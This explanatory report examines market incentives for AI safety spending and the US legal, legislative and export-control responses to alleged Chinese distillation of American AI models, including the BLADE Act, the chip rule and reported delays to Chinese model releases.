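Competition does not always work against safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026), a theoretical study, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. These accidents cost the agencies money. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce them by paying for more safety training, but the provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

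If an agency does some of the training itself, it aims for a total of

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

examples, counting the provider's contribution. Here $\lambda$ is the price of an example, $b$ is the cost of accidents when there is little safety training, and $\beta$ is how quickly more examples reduce them. $A$ measures how much the agency's profit depends on its costs, which is where competition comes in. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. It counts this as a gain, although for the agencies as a group much of it cancels out.

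The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with fairly similar services (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a $\beta$ of 1. It uses 100 for the level that two competing agencies choose.

| Competing agencies | Level each chooses | Level that maximises the industry's profit | Level that is best for the industry and its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |

Competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. When there are five, they even spend more than is best for the industry and its customers together, though the last column leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Yet each agency chooses a lower level when there are five than when there are two, because it earns less and has less to protect. More competition can therefore lower companies' safety spending while widening the gap between that spending and the level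 that would maximise the industry's profit.

The provider may spend too little on safety, because the work benefits every agency and the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees. In the model, it spends more when it has more power to bargain over those fees. If the agencies could switch to a cheap copy, the provider would presumably have less bargaining power and so less reason to spend on safety. But Tsoy's main model has no rival provider, so it doesn't test this.

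It also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that all the agencies are alike and that AI doesn't transform their market. It fits small, frequent failures that lose money for the companies using the AI or damage their reputations. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers about refunds. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid, because the agency would bear almost none of the damage.

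## Law and government measures against copying, and their first results

A developer can make its model harder to distil, but it needs a court or a government to punish a company that distils it anyway. American law offers several possible claims, but all of them are weak against a company in China.

### What existing law offers

The simplest legal claim is breach of contract. Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the campaigns they detected broke their terms of service. Helen Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

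A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a Chinese developer used Claude through a reseller, Anthropic's contract was with whoever opened the accounts, often under a false name. A developer that bought records of other people's conversations may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Even if an American court awarded damages, Anthropic would struggle to collect them from a company whose staff and assets are in China.

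Copyright applies even to people who signed nothing, but it probably doesn't cover a model's answers, for the reasons set out in *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026). In *Feist v. Rural*, the US Supreme Court held that copyright protects original expression, not facts. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal court confirmed that a work needs a human author, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear an appeal. If nobody is the author of Claude's answers, training on them infringes nobody's copyright. Copyright also excludes methods of operation. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a court held that these include a computer program's menus.

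Karim, who teaches at Monash University's business school in Malaysia, applies this conclusion only to traditional doctrine. He compares the distiller to a student who takes notes at a professor's public lectures and later builds a course from them. The comparison fits an ordinary customer better than someone who returns under a false name after a ban. American developers have a reason not to argue for stronger copyright, since they are in court defending their own training on other people's books and articles.

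Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids obtaining the information by improper means, but working out how a product functions by using it is normally lawful. Most of a model's answers are not secret, because the developer sells them. Toner suggests that distillation might still violate this law where it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. Hidden reasoning traces may be a stronger candidate for protection, since OpenAI encrypts them and says distillers tricked its models into writing them out. For such a claim to succeed, a court would have to accept that text a model generated for a customer was the developer's secret.

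The law works better against ordinary theft. Toner cites the case of Linwei Ding, who took confidential files about Google's AI chips while he worked at the company. In January 2026 prosecutors won a conviction against him for economic espionage, the first such conviction in a case about AI. Ding had copied documents, and he lived in the United States, where prosecutors could reach him.

The remaining possibility is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers is in a similar position. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the customer had used a false identity, but an indictment has little effect on engineers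 who stay in China.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to government agencies on adversarial distillation of American AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments: the government would tell American AI companies who was distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum took effect immediately but, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes, imposed no consequences.

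Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, wrote that as detection improved, companies that had built on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Three months later, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, so it did not look fragile. Kratsios also warned that distillation can strip out safeguards, and he counted mechanisms that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking" among them. The memorandum offers no benefit to developers that keep the safeguards of the models they copy.

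PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless and said they smeared the country's AI industry. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June a presidential memo directed senior officials, including the defense secretary, to work with companies to prevent the theft and copying of advanced models. GovExec (2026) describes the memo as covering data centres too.

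Competition law complicates the plan to help companies coordinate. Toner says private conversations suggest that companies' lawyers advise them to limit what they share about distillation, for fear of antitrust claims. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassure these companies, as the two agencies did in 2014 for companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

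In June, Ohio congressman Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about AI security risks or coordinate strategies to reduce those risks through delay. This might do more for safety than any measure aimed at distillers, because leading developers say they cannot slow down alone, and an exemption could let them lawfully agree to slow down together.

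### The bills in Congress

The first measure was H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would cost about $35 million up to 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

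The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had distilled closed American models and who had supplied them with accounts. Commerce would publish their names. As IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains, officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The President could also choose to freeze their assets.

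The U.S. Senate bill *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, follows the same plan but makes the penalties compulsory. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 August with two colleagues. An announcement from Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), says the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions, but the bill's text says officials "shall" impose them. The President could waive them by certifying to Congress that doing so served the national interest.

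A Just Security article published before the Senate bill appeared argued that penalties should stay optional so that a president can offer to postpone them if a Chinese company stops distilling. Automatic sanctions would leave the president nothing to bargain with. The waiver would restore some of that flexibility.

A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, October 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models.

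| Bill | Penalties for distillers | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Optional | Committee approval, 22 April |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Compulsory unless the President grants a waiver | Referral to the Senate Banking Committee, 5 August |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | None | Announcement, 22 October |

GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) gives the Senate bill's status. Supporters tried to speed up the House bill. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, promoted it in June along with several bills on chips. Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

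If the BLADE Act passes, the Commerce Department will have 210 days, or about seven months, to put the first distillers on the Entity List. Epoch AI's January estimate of the average lag between Chinese and American models was also seven months, so a follower could release its copy before any penalty took effect.

### Who could break the rules

The offence in the BLADE Act, called a model extraction attack, is taking capabilities from a closed American model without permission in order to build or improve another. The distiller must also have got around access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the distiller's purpose from the volume of queries, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic based its February accusations on similar evidence.

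Breaking the terms of service would be enough, even without fraud. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026) objects to the House bill's similar reliance on terms of service because these are private contracts that change often and prohibit many things that pose little security risk. It argues that Congress should punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

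The objection is especially strong against the Senate bill, because its penalties reach beyond China. The bill's definition of a "person of concern" includes any foreigner who carries out such an attack, wherever they are based. A start-up in Paris or Seoul that trained on Claude's answers could be put on the Entity List, even if it had paid full price under its own name, while an American company that did the same would face only a lawsuit.

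Critics argue that bans on distillation entrench the leading developers. The U.S. Senate bill could do this by letting the owners of the best closed models decide which foreign companies may learn from those models, and change that decision by editing their terms. Fewer developers would then be able to enter the market, which would reduce diversity.

But the bill does not cover other kinds of copying. A follower could still use DeepSeek's published training recipe or build on Kimi's weights. If sanctions did stop distillation, the surviving followers would have more reason to develop their own methods, and their models might become less alike. The net effect on diversity would depend on how many followers could survive without distillation.

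The bills' sponsors want to lengthen the American lead. Kim hopes to keep it "as large a lead as possible", and Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, says each month the United States gains is a month to build safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports part of this argument, because a leader that knows it is well ahead can take the time to be careful. But a leader can also use the month to build a more powerful model, and the BLADE Act does not require it to work on safeguards instead.

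The other sponsor, Pat Harrigan, believes China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind. He says its companies copy American models for 5 to 10% of the cost and plan to overtake once the American market falters. He gives no evidence of such a plan. Most recent estimates put the lag at three to seven months, and the Chinese companies' efforts to rent chips abroad suggest they would spend more on computing if they could.

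### The Entity List and the chip rule

The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List without a new law. Just Security recommended listing in the spring as the first penalty for the accused developers. American officials threatened sanctions after Kimi K3 came out in July, and Hansen was still calling for listings in November.

The Commerce Department had already put one of the accused companies, Z.AI, on its Entity List in January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu, over alleged help to China's military. Z.AI still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after that. A listing makes American technology harder to buy, but it doesn't prevent a reseller from passing on Claude's answers.

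It also creates work for American cloud providers, which would have to check whether their customers had links to a listed company. Freezing a developer's assets would go further. American companies build on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and a freeze on an alleged copier could stop them from using its models. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported in July that China had warned Washington over the threat of sanctions. If China responded by limiting access to its models, that would hurt the same American companies.

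In November the government restricted computing instead. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, without importing them. On 16 November Commerce announced a 132-page rule meant to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models this way. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, sets out the main provisions:

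- New restrictions apply to data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, a group of more than 20 that includes China.
- Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, because Commerce considers it unusually likely that buyers there will pass the chips on.
- Data centres must check who owns or controls their customers.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences.

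Because the rule targets computing, it slows original research as well as copying, and it may make copying relatively more attractive. DeepSeek needed hundreds of chips for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, while the s1 team taught a smaller model to reason with about seven chip-hours and another model's reasoning traces. A developer that loses computing therefore has more reason to train on the outputs of another developer's model, which would make its own models more like the leaders'. Defences against distillation have the opposite effect, since a developer that can't use those outputs needs more computing of its own. Together, the two measures leave a follower without the outputs or the computing to replace them.

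The rule helps safety because delaying a model with strong hacking skills gives defenders longer to fix the flaws it could exploit. After Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman, president of its competitor OpenAI, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. However, the rule doesn't distinguish between careful and careless developers, and a developer short of chips may cut safety work before anything that customers notice.

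### The first reported delays

Reuters reported the first results on 26 November in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. Moonshot, which usually takes six months between major releases, expected to need at least 12 if it lost all its overseas computing. Reuters cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

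| Effect | Cause given | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its planned November release | Partly better defences against distillation | Two people for the delay, one of them for the cause | Has happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | The chip rule | The same person who gave the cause of the first delay | Possible |
| Moonshot's interval between major releases doubles or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | People familiar with the matter | Possible |

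The chip rule probably explains little of the missed November date. Commerce announced the rule in mid-November, when a model due by the end of the month should have been almost ready. The timing fits defences against copying better, since Anthropic tightened its own between the end of August and October.

The evidence that the defences had an effect still comes from one anonymous person, who called them only part of the cause. Reuters does not say whether this person works for Z.AI. Someone close to the company might prefer to blame American defences rather than its own engineers, but that also implies that Z.AI depended on rivals' outputs, which it has little reason to admit. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

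GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the existing model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4. Training a model that large takes far more computing and can easily run late for ordinary reasons.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives another reason for doubt, because it attributes Z.AI's progress mainly to reinforcement learning on more varied tasks, which a company cannot simply distil from a rival. If so, losing access to Claude should not delay a whole model for long, although a shortage of good examples at an early stage could still delay later stages. The article also estimates that Z.AI releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so any delay in Z.AI's training would quickly delay its public releases.

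The measures have not stopped Z.AI from releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, scarcity may be pushing the company to develop its own methods, much as Moonshot says a lack of computing power pushed it to do.

Moonshot's forecast concerns computing, not distillation, and assumes the company loses all its access to computing overseas. The effect on its lag would be large. If its models still arrive three months behind the best closed ones, as Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the leaders advance steadily, then with six months between releases the lag grows from three months to nine before a new model cuts it back to three, and averages six. With 12 months between releases, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. Both averages assume that each new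 model is still only three months behind when it arrives, which is optimistic for a company with less computing.

Anthropic announced its latest defences on 12 October and Commerce announced the chip rule five weeks later, so researchers had little time to see the effect of stronger defences alone. If a Chinese model now comes out late, either the defences or the chip rule could be the reason.

### Objections to a campaign against distillation

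Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was probably not the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so quickly. She called Chinese scientists and engineers innovative and listed other ways American companies lose secrets. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned details of how it builds its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. The worst loss would be the weights of a leading model, which nobody can obtain by distillation.

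She therefore warned that measures aimed only at distillation "could easily end up being harmful on net". Such measures might restrict how American companies sell their products, or divert staff from detecting Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks. The delay of GLM-5.5 suggests that blocking distillation can have some effect, but is consistent with her view that other factors matter at least as much. The developers also introduced their own defences without any of the bills.

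Chinese officials defend distillation as standard practice. Toner's account partly supports them, since Google makes its cheaper Gemini models this way and academics often distil commercial models. She distinguishes these uses from the alleged campaigns, which aimed to build competing products. China's complaint of a double standard has some basis, because the BLADE Act protects closed models only if Americans own them, so an American company could distil a closed Chinese model without violating the Act.

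None of these measures rewards a follower for copying safeguards as well as skills, and the BLADE Act could even punish a foreign developer for copying safeguards. If the developer sent Claude thousands of dangerous requests and trained its own model on the refusals, it would break Anthropic's terms by using Claude to improve another model, just as it would if it copied Claude's programming skills.

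Some safety practices can spread without distillation. Toner argues that developers should not use intellectual property protection as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She wants them to disclose the results of safety tests, the behaviour they train their models to show and their reasons for thinking a model is safe enough to release. She says little of this overlaps with the secrets that help a rival build a better model. A follower could learn from these disclosures how a leader tests for danger, and outsiders could ask why the follower did not do the same.

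Leaders could also license safeguards. The BLADE Act exempts any training that a model's owner permits, so Anthropic could let followers train on Claude's refusals but not on its code. It could require them to pass an outside safety test first, much like the rewards for careful rivals in Han and colleagues' race model. A follower would have little reason to accept the offer if the safeguards drove away customers, unless the government promised something in return, such as a licence for chips.
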